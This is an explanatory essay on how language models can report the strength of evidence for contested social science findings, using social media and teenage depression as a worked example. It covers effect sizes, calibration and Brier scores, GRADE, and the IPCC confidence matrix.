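# How language models should report the strength of evidence on contested social science findings

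## What it means to report the strength of evidence

Reporting the strength of evidence means choosing wording that matches how far the whole body of relevant studies supports each claim. Language models write as fluently about unsettled questions as about settled ones, so people who ask an AI assistant about a disputed finding in psychology, sociology or economics have only the wording of the answer to show them how well research supports the finding. Accurate wording matters most for contested findings, which are empirical claims that informed people dispute because the evidence is mixed, because some people find the implications unwelcome, or both.

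Suppose a parent asks whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. One assistant replies that social media is causing an epidemic of teenage depression. Another replies that the question is complex, studies disagree, and every child is different.

The confident reply is overclaiming, which means stating a claim more firmly, broadly or causally than the evidence supports. It presents a disputed cause as a fact about a whole generation. The evasive reply is reflexive hedging, which means adding qualifications because a topic is sensitive, whatever the evidence. Nothing in it is false, but an assistant could give the same reply whether a hundred good trials had found severe harm or none, so the parent learns nothing about the research.

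Professional bodies have also reached different conclusions on this question. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three American reports from 2023 and 2024. The US Surgeon General's office called for policies that further limit children's access to social media. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, and the American Psychological Association concluded that social media use is not inherently beneficial or harmful. The three bodies drew on similar kinds of research, yet their source lists overlapped by less than 1%. An assistant that paraphrased whichever report it retrieved could give the parent any of these answers.

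A better reply would address each part of the question separately. Teenagers who spend more time on social media report slightly more depression on average. In small trials, people who cut down had modestly fewer symptoms. How much social media has contributed to the rise in teenage distress remains unsettled.

### Four meanings of "confidence"

In research on language models, "confidence" usually means a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which each model was given a question with its earlier answer and asked to pick a label from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) adds the requirement that the estimate should change whenever a change in the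 available evidence makes a correct answer more or less likely.

When scientists speak of confidence in a finding, they are often talking about the evidence for it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. Its example is a coin that someone flips and covers. If the coin is ordinary, there are excellent grounds for putting the probability of heads at one half. If a suspected trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads, and the probability depends on what one knows about the trickster. A figure of "50%" on its own can therefore reflect either good knowledge of a chance event or ignorance. To keep these two cases apart, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Guidance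 Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) reserves "about as likely as not" for probabilities of 33 to 66% and tells authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge.

A model can be very sure that evidence is weak. If a user asks whether research has established that heavy social media use causes behavioural addiction, the model may answer, with 95% confidence, that it has not. The 95% does not support the claim about addiction, though a user who saw only the number might well think it did. Strong evidence does not guarantee truth either. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) included 395 once-standard medical practices that randomised trials later overturned. When asked to state a grade for the evidence behind clinical claims, the 22 models in that study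 did no better than chance, so a model's fluency about a topic is a poor guide to how well it understands the evidence.

Experts can agree that a claim is probably true and also agree that the evidence for it is weak. In *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, Capraro, Globig and colleagues asked a panel of researchers about 26 claims, with separate questions on whether each was probably true and how much evidence supported it. Most believed that heavy use can fragment attention and cause behavioural addiction, but 97.4% and 92.2% respectively later agreed that the evidence was only correlational. Over 56% thought that delaying smartphones, setting a minimum age of 16 for social media and keeping phones out of schools would generally help, while over 93% agreed that the evidence was too preliminary to support or challenge such measures. "Most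 experts agree" would be true of either majority, so an assistant has to state what they agree on. The percentages also describe only this panel, which grew partly through members' recommendations, and critics may have been more likely to drop out.

The wording of a statement affects how many experts will sign it. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch make this point in After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, though they have a stake because the 26 claims came from Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Two thirds of the panel had thought it probably true that heavy use can cause social deprivation. The final statement was only that the strength and direction of any effect probably depend on individual and social factors, and 96.7% accepted it. Near-unanimous agreement with such a mild statement is weak evidence of anything. Some of the panel's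 conclusions did not have to be weakened in this way. All 122 experts who rated the statement accepted that there is evidence that chronic sleep deprivation can cause a decline in mental health. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as plain fact when evidence and understanding are overwhelming, and an assistant that hedges such a finding misreports it.

The size of an effect is independent of the strength of the evidence for it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans". Van der Bles and colleagues explain that the shared label means the evidence for a link is similarly convincing. The label does not indicate how much cancer each one causes, and the public has often misunderstood it.

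### The vocabulary of a research result

Effect size is the magnitude of a difference or relationship. To compare two groups, researchers often divide the gap between their averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. The result is called d, or g after a correction for small samples. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined 10 randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found g = 0.25 in favour of cutting down. If symptom scores follow a bell curve, a random person who cut down would have fewer symptoms than a random person who did not about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For the relationship between two measures, researchers use the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so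 r = 0.10 corresponds to 1%.

A confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For the 10 trials, the 95% interval ran from 0.10 to 0.41. If researchers repeated a study many times and the statistical assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for sampling error. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study of 1,195 young people, linked more than two hours of daily use, compared with less than one, to 6.3 additional cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people at the next annual survey (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). Because the study did not assign hours of use, some unmeasured trait of heavy users could account for part of the difference, and a narrower interval would not rule that out.

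By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero (p < 0.05). The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false, and it does not measure importance. In a sample of 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.02 is highly significant but accounts for only 0.04% of the variation.

Power is the probability that a study reaches significance if an effect of a given size is real. The trials that May and colleagues pooled averaged about 149 participants. For a trial of that size with two equal groups and a true effect of 0.25, the standard formula gives a power of roughly 33%; reaching 80% would take about 500 people. About two in three such trials would miss the effect, so an assistant that reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" will often miss real effects.

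Meta-analysis statistically pools many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This raises statistical power, but the average can hide large differences between results. The I² statistic estimates the share of variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. It was 47% for the 10 trials. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents* pooled results from 24 studies and found an I² of 99.79%. An average of results that different may not describe any of the populations studied. Pooling also doesn't change how the studies were designed, so combining a hundred correlational studies gives a precise correlation but doesn't settle whether it is causal.

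Publication bias arises because significant results are more likely to be published. *Psychological “effects” of digital technology* reports a pooled correlation of 0.275 between digital technology use and depression. The correlation fell to 0.212 after a correction that estimates the missing weak results and adds them back. Low power makes the bias worse. In the 149-person trial above, only an observed effect of about 0.32 or more would be significant, so every significant result in the expected direction would overstate the true effect of 0.25.

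In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. This is meant to limit another source of inflated results, the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. The label alone may guarantee less than readers expect. *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs Could Improve Implementation* points out that people have applied it to different documents produced at different times, and that these do not always include registration of the study.

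Researchers have long used the terms "reproducibility", "robustness" and "replication" inconsistently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines each. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and the same analysis. Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses. Replication means testing the same claim with data not used in the original study. A reproduction would reveal a typing error in a spreadsheet formula, but a result from an unrepresentative sample might be reproducible and robust and still fail to replicate.

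SCORE, a large American programme that tested published claims across the social and behavioural sciences, ran all three checks. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that when independent analysts reanalysed the data behind 100 papers, 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size. An assistant can more safely repeat the direction of a single study's finding than its magnitude.

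### Calibration and the Brier score

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence should be true. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibration from expressed certainty, which is how firmly a claim is worded. When rewriting a text, most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise its certainty as to lower it. A model could therefore have a well-calibrated estimate and still word the claim too firmly.

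The Brier score puts a number on the quality of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between each forecast p and its outcome o, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Suppose three assistants forecast whether five published claims will hold up in a replication, and two of them do.

| Claim | Outcome | Varied forecast | Squared gap | Always 95% | Squared gap | Always 50% | Squared gap |
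|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | | 0.134 | | 0.5425 | | 0.25 |

The assistant with varied forecasts does best even though its forecast for claim C was badly wrong. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so 0.25 is a natural benchmark.

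Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating their honest estimate. If the true chance of an event is q and the assistant states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The score penalizes overclaiming and needless hedging equally when the errors are the same size. For example, stating 50% for something that is 90% likely adds 0.16 on average, and so does stating 90% for something that is 50% likely.

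An assistant can be well calibrated and still fail to separate the claims that hold up from those that don't. If it gave 40% to all five claims, it would be perfectly calibrated here, since two of the five held up, but it would score 0.24, barely better than the benchmark. Five forecasts are also far too few to judge calibration; a real test needs hundreds. A harder problem is that Brier scores require outcomes, and many contested claims never get a clear one. A label such as "low confidence" can't be scored this way either, because it isn't a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to interpret their confidence levels as probabilities. When a claim has no clear outcome or the assistant gives only a label, evaluators have to compare the assistant's description with a careful grading of the evidence.

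### Why social science is a hard case

Effects in social science tend to be small, so modest biases can create or erase them. About half of SCORE's replications succeeded, and the typical correlation across all of them was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) analysed 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and found only a very weak link between time spent on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression.

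The measures are often indirect. The Australian study relied on teenagers' own reports of their hours online and their symptoms, and adolescents are poor judges of their screen time, as Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski note. Total hours also combine very different activities. A weak correlation with such a crude measure might mean that the harm is small or that it is concentrated in particular uses, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

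Experiments can settle only some causal questions. Researchers can ask volunteers to give up social media for a period, but they cannot assign one group of children to grow up in a world without it, and a volunteer who abstains still lives among friends who use it. An hour online is also an hour not spent on sleep, exercise or company, so researchers who record only screen time cannot tell which change caused the harm. The trials that May and colleagues pooled are therefore decent evidence about the effects of cutting down on social media, but much weaker evidence about what caused a generation's distress.

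People also want these findings to come out a certain way. Governments are restricting teenagers' access to social media, and readers can take claims about sex or ethnicity as judgments of themselves. Some of these disputes are about what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Cotton and Gleeson think the weak link between social media use and harm suggests that restricting access may miss the broader picture. Haidt and Rausch argue that legislators should act on the balance of probability, and that parents may reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence. An assistant can tell a parent how strong the evidence of harm is without deciding how much evidence the parent should need before taking a phone away.

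## Breaking a question into claims that can be graded

No single kind of study could fully answer the question "Does social media harm teenagers?" A survey can show whether heavy users are more depressed, and an experiment can show whether cutting down helps, but neither can determine what a government should do. An assistant that attaches one level of confidence to the whole question will be wrong about some part of it, so it should start by splitting the question into claims and grading each one.

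Most disputes in social science involve six kinds of claim: whether a difference or relationship exists, how large it is, where and for whom it holds, whether the measure captures the behaviour of interest, what causes the difference or relationship, and what people should do about it. Good evidence for one kind does not carry over to the others. The table applies the list to social media and depression. "Low" means the evidence is weak, not that the claim is probably false.

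| Kind of claim | Claim about social media | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Teenagers who use social media more report more depression on average | High |
| Size | The average relationship is small | High for the average, lower for any one group |
| Scope | The relationship is stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11 | Low |
| Measurement | Total hours capture the kind of use that matters | Low |
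| Cause | Cutting down for a few weeks slightly reduces young adults' symptoms | Moderate |
| Cause | Cutting down reduces teenagers' symptoms | Low |
| Cause | Social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression | Low |
| Action | Governments should keep under-16s off social media | Not an empirical claim |

### Social media and teenage depression

There is good evidence that children's social media use is related to symptoms of depression. Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, gathered 153 studies that followed children over time, 69 of them on social media. Children who used social media more tended to have more symptoms of depression (r = 0.09, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.12), and the relationship remained when the researchers kept only the studies they had rated good.

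A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in symptoms. If both measures follow a joint normal distribution, then of two random teenagers, the heavier user would have the worse symptoms about 53% of the time. Researchers who accept this figure still disagree about its importance. Teague and colleagues call such differences small but meaningful, and compare them to the differences linked to physical inactivity. The psychologist Chris Ferguson replies in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* that effects this small may be methodological noise. An assistant can state the size of the correlation firmly and also report the dispute over its importance.

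The claim is less certain for particular groups. Teague and colleagues found a weaker relationship with depression at ages 6 to 11 than at 12 to 15, but few studies allowed the comparison. Of the 153 studies, 122 came from Europe or North America and only one from Latin America, so a parent in São Paulo should get a more tentative answer than a parent in Leeds. Results for one outcome also may not hold for another. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Addiction-like use and depression appeared to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, but the researchers found no similar cycle for anxiety.

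That study measured compulsive use, not time spent. Someone can spend three hours a day messaging friends without feeling any loss of control. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a review by 14 scholars for the British government's science and technology department, found that content can have good or bad effects depending on its type. The measure of depression matters too. Teague and colleagues found a weaker relationship when clinicians or research staff assessed the symptoms than when children reported their own. One possible reason is that a teenager in a low mood gives gloomier answers about everything, including time online.

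Following children over time can show whether social media use or symptoms came first, but it does not rule out other explanations. Amy Orben, whose team carried out the DSIT review, told the Science Media Centre that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media. Adjusting for children's earlier symptoms would help address this, but only about 21% of the effect sizes that Teague and colleagues extracted were adjusted for earlier outcomes.

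Experiments provide better evidence about cause. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 experiments that restricted some participants' use, and the restricted groups ended with slightly fewer symptoms of depression (g = 0.22, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.32). Most of the experiments lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age. The paper nevertheless estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could plausibly relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That figure deserves much less confidence than the 0.22, because it extends the result to people and places that the experiments barely covered. DSIT found no experiments that tested whether reducing healthy adolescents' time on social media changed their mental health.

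Even two experiments on the same topic may test different causal claims. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four preregistered experiments with more than 870 young adults. Asking them to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. But most of them exceeded the limit, and in the three experiments with a 30-minute cap, they cut only about 12 to 29 minutes from nearly three hours of daily use. This is decent evidence that telling people to cut back does little for their mental health, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they did cut back.

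A further causal claim is that the spread of social media contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness after the early 2010s. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, treat this as the "historical trends question" and separate it from the "product safety question" of whether social media is safe for adolescents now. They answer that social media is unsafe and that its spread did contribute to the rise, but acknowledge that present-day surveys and experiments cannot settle the historical question on their own.

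They also count harms that a correlation with depression would largely miss. In an internal Instagram survey they cite, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. That figure is compatible with a small average relationship between social media use and depression, and it does not show that social media caused a generation's depression. Because "harm" can refer to either unwanted sexual advances or depression, an assistant has to specify which one it means.

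### Why "should" needs separate handling

Whether governments should keep children off social media depends partly on facts and partly on how much people value different outcomes. Suppose p is the probability that social media causes serious harm which a restriction would prevent. Let H be the cost of wrongly doing nothing and C the cost of wrongly restricting. Restricting has the lower expected cost when pH > (1 − p)C, which means when

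p > C / (C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly doing nothing is four times as bad as wrongly acting, the threshold falls to 20%. Research can improve the estimate of p and describe what each mistake would involve, but no study can establish how many teenagers' lost friendships are as bad as one case of depression.

Haidt and Rausch explicitly say that a needless restriction would do little harm, since children would mainly have to wait until 16, but that a wrong verdict of safety would be catastrophic. By this formula, harms this unequal would justify acting at a probability well below 50%, which is less than their own balance-of-probability standard requires. Someone who cares more about teenagers' freedom, or about isolated teenagers who find support online, could accept the same p and still oppose the restriction.

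Part of the policy question is still empirical. Dods Political Intelligence's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* points out that evidence of harm is not evidence that a ban would help. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% after about three months. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but because four in ten still had accounts, this is little evidence about a ban that kept children off social media. The report also found a possible downside. Among parents whose children used social media, the share unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

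An assistant can grade claims about whether a ban reduces use, improves wellbeing or has side effects. It should then explain which value judgements the decision depends on, rather than giving the recommendation a level of confidence as if it were another finding. This explanation would be needed even if the causal evidence were clear. As Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski note, values and societal goals also guide social policy.

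### Generic statements

"Social media harms teenagers" is a generic statement, a claim about a group with no quantity or scope. People accept generics on very different grounds. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. "Social media harms teenagers" could mean that it harms a few teenagers badly, that it harms most of them slightly, or that it raises average harm by a small amount. "Men prefer younger partners" is similarly ambiguous. A reader cannot tell what quantity such a sentence implies, and a writer can defend it by choosing whichever meaning the evidence supports.

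In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how different readers interpret such statements. They took 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine journals and wrote each in three forms: a bare generic, a past-tense version, and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Each participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each form, and rated on five-point scales how widely each applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to use or share it. The participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

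For the bare generics, ratings differed from those of laypeople by the following number of points:

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Scientists in the relevant fields interpreted generics more narrowly than laypeople did, and both models interpreted them more broadly. A psychologist who writes "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages listeners' self-disclosure" may therefore intend a more modest claim than a layperson takes from it. Across all groups, changing a generic to the past tense lowered ratings of how widely it applied by 0.36 points, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. But the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by 0.49 points more than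 laypeople's, so it is a weak safeguard for lay readers, who need one most.

In the study, human participants and models also chose the wording that would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized result. Among the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time. Fifty responses from one model show how consistent that model is, not how models in general behave, and newer models may answer differently. Responding to a survey also differs from answering a user. Still, ChatGPT-5's preference fits with the finding in Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, that many models broadened the conclusions of papers they summarised.

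The generic "Smoking causes lung cancer" is useful without a percentage, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept generics that the evidence warrants. But a generic about a small average difference between overlapping groups leaves out the size of the difference, which is most of what a reader needs to know.

### Turning an average difference into plain terms

A difference of d = 0.5 means little to most people, but two conversions make it easier to picture. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group. The overlap is the area that the two groups' distributions share.

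Suppose scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and the averages differ by dσ. If we draw one person at random from each group, the gap between their scores is also normally distributed, with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√2. The chance that the gap is positive is therefore

P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, at a distance of d/2 standard deviations from each. The area they share consists of one tail from each curve, which gives

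overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

The last two columns of the table show the ratio of higher-group members to lower-group members above a high cutoff, assuming the groups are the same size. The cutoff is measured from the lower group's average.

| d | Probability of superiority | Overlap | Ratio above 2 SD | Ratio above 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 92% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 80% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
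| 0.8 | 71% | 69% | 5.1 | 10.3 |

At d = 0.5, you can infer little about a person from their group, yet almost three quarters of the people above the 2 SD cutoff come from the group with the higher average. Two groups can mostly overlap even when most people at an extreme come from one of them, so an assistant that mentions only one of these facts can make the difference seem smaller or larger than it is.

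The pooled effect of restricting social media, g = 0.22, gives a probability of superiority of about 56%. This does not mean that 56% of people benefited. The same average effect could arise if everyone improved a little or a minority improved a lot, and comparing the two groups' distributions can't show which happened.

Random measurement error also shrinks d, because it widens the spread of scores without moving the averages. The observed d equals the true d multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of variation in scores that is not error. With a reliability of 0.7, a true d of 0.5 would appear as about 0.42.

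The tail ratios depend most heavily on the assumptions. Depression scores are often skewed, with many people reporting few symptoms, and a normal curve can then be badly wrong at the top of the scale. Even if two groups have the same average, a 10% larger standard deviation gives one of them about 1.5 times as many members above the 2 SD cutoff, nearly the same ratio as for d = 0.2. An assistant should therefore use data on the extremes where they exist, rather than infer the extremes from the averages.

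## Grading a body of evidence

After splitting a question into claims, an assistant has to judge how well the evidence supports each one. Even experts do this unreliably without a set of rules. The most widely used rules in medicine are GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which over 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

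### How GRADE works

*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) defines certainty as how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the true quantity of interest. Graders rate each outcome separately, so the same trials can receive different grades. For example, nine trials tested compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in deep veins was high certainty. Certainty was moderate for clots in surface veins because the confidence interval included the possibility of no benefit. It was low for swelling because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the people using it knew who had worn stockings.

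Graders first choose which claim they are rating their certainty in. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the claim that an effect exists from the claim that it is large enough to matter to patients. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the treated groups had 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 6 to 52 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so graders would not lower the grade for "corticosteroids reduce deaths". If only a reduction of at least 10 per 1,000 counts as important, the interval includes reductions too small to matter, and the grade for "corticosteroids importantly reduce deaths" falls by one level. The grade would not fall if the threshold were 5 per 1,000.

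Evidence from randomised trials starts with a grade of high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. Graders then look for five problems. They lower the grade by one level for each serious problem and by two for each very serious one, but never below very low.

| Reason to lower the grade | What graders look for | Example |
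|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as heavy dropout or unblinded assessment | In the only long-term trial of surgery for slipped discs, the surgeon rated the results, knowing who had had surgery |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ widely for no known reason | Trials of probiotics for children's diarrhoea disagreed on how much they shortened it (I² = 79%) |
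| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the claim | Most trials of a heart treatment enrolled people with diabetes, but the claim covers everyone |
| Imprecision | A confidence interval that crosses the chosen threshold, or too few participants | The stocking trials could not rule out a small increase in surface clots |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies are missing | Fourteen small trials of a haemorrhoid treatment, with 1,432 patients in total, showed large benefits |

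Graders can also raise a grade, mostly for observational evidence. A large effect may justify raising it one level if the risk more than doubles or halves, and two levels if the risk changes fivefold. Cyclists who wore helmets had about a third of the odds of a head injury compared with those who didn't, a difference that is hard to attribute to cautious people choosing helmets. A dose-response pattern can also justify a higher grade. The painkiller rofecoxib was linked to a 33% higher risk of heart problems at low doses and a 119% higher risk at high doses.

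The remaining reason is that any likely bias would have made the effect look smaller. Studies covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in private for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones. Non-profit hospitals probably treated sicker patients, so the true difference may be larger than observed.

### Certainty and recommendations

A certainty grade is separate from a recommendation about what to do. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome, and guideline panels then use a different process to weigh the outcomes together. Panels also consider patients' values, costs, feasibility and equity. A panel can therefore be justified in recommending against an expensive treatment when high-certainty evidence shows only a tiny benefit.

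Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) generally reserve a panel's strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. When certainty is low, the panel usually makes a conditional recommendation, which leaves more room for individual circumstances. An assistant can follow the same rule when a user asks for advice.

### The IPCC's evidence and agreement matrix

Climate scientists seldom have randomised trials, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead grades its findings on evidence and agreement. Under the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, report authors describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and describe agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, on a five-level scale from very low to very high.

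| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Intermediate | Higher | Highest confidence |
| Medium agreement | Lower | Intermediate | Higher |
| Low agreement | Lowest confidence | Lower | Intermediate |

The guidance shows the direction in which confidence rises across the cells but does not assign each cell a fixed level, so authors have to use their judgement. A separate scale covers the likelihood of outcomes.

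*Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) uses 612 graded conclusions from the panel's latest full assessment to test whether models can assign the same confidence levels. The panel graded the two parts of one conclusion separately instead of averaging them. It had high confidence in a trend in airborne particles recorded in northern ice cores, but low confidence that similar changes had occurred elsewhere.

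The matrix can record high agreement but limited evidence, which is the position Capraro and colleagues' panel took on smartphones and attention. GRADE covers agreement among study results but not among experts. The matrix may give too much credit to agreement in a field whose members share an assumption.

### Systems built for social research

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, rates the evidence on teaching methods with up to five padlocks. The starting rating depends on how many studies meet the foundation's criteria. A topic can then lose padlocks if, for example, many of the studies were not randomised, many evaluators had links to the programme, or the results vary for unexplained reasons. The foundation also gives padlocks to individual trials, based on their design, size and dropout.

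Counting studies is easy to explain, but it favours a large literature even when the evidence is weak. GRADE raters judge imprecision by the number of participants and the width of the confidence interval, and Schünemann and colleagues tell them not to cite the number of studies as a reason for imprecision. The padlock ratings, however, make independent evaluation an explicit criterion, which matters in education because developers often test their own programmes.

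In 2020, the psychologists Hans IJzerman, Neil Lewis and colleagues proposed nine "evidence readiness levels" for psychology, modelled on the scale NASA uses for new technology. Researchers begin by working with the people affected by a problem to define it. They later validate their measures, test causes in the laboratory, and run large trials of a solution in conditions close to those of actual use. The top level requires successful use in a crisis.

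These levels measure how ready a finding is for use, so they are a poor guide to whether it is true. A laboratory effect that hundreds of teams have replicated could still be rated in the middle of the scale. An assistant could use the levels when a head teacher asks whether to adopt a programme, but they don't help when someone asks whether men and women differ in what they want from a partner.

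### Objections to GRADE in social science

Many social scientists object that GRADE gives almost all of their work a starting rating of low. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three medical reviews and complained that it treats "observational studies" as one group. A study that follows two similar groups and adjusts for their differences starts at the same level as one that measures a single group before and after a treatment.

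Social research also rarely qualifies for an upgrade for large effects. An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to d = 0.38, using the formula d = ln(OR) × √3/π, and a doubled risk corresponds to at least that much. The link between social media use and depression that Teague and colleagues found, r = 0.09, is equivalent to d = 0.18. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer could earn a high grade without a randomised trial because the effect is so large, but few causes in social science have effects of that size.

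For small causal effects, though, the low starting level is reasonable. A modest difference between heavy and light users, such as in family income, could produce a correlation of 0.09 on its own. GRADE also lets graders who use ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist for bias in non-randomised studies, start every study at high and then lower the grade for the bias they find. Schünemann and colleagues expect the grade to fall two levels in nearly every case, so the result is usually the same as starting at low. But a reviewer who thinks a natural experiment removed most of the bias can argue for a higher grade.

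GRADE's starting levels fit questions about whether an intervention works, but they make little sense for a descriptive claim such as "teenagers who use social media more report more depression". To establish that claim, researchers need representative samples and good measures, not random assignment. GRADE's developers already start evidence from cohort studies at high for prognosis, where the question is how often something happens to a defined group. An assistant can likewise start observational evidence at high for descriptive claims.

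Claims about what caused a change are harder to grade. The evidence on whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression includes the timing of the rise, comparisons between countries, short experiments and surveys. GRADE has no simple step for combining such different kinds of evidence. The IPCC matrix allows it, but relies more on the assessors' judgment.

### How well graders agree

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group to grade the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance, reliability between two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Without GRADE, the members agreed no more than the students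 did. But many of the researchers had helped develop GRADE, and all the raters had completed two training exercises.

Hartling and colleagues found much worse agreement. Two experienced reviewers graded each review, and their reliability on the overall grade was 0.44 for one review and 0.18 for another. The researchers could not calculate reliability for the third review, but the reviewers agreed 58% of the time. Reliability on precision was low in all three reviews, at about 0.2, partly because nobody had decided in advance how large an effect had to be to matter.

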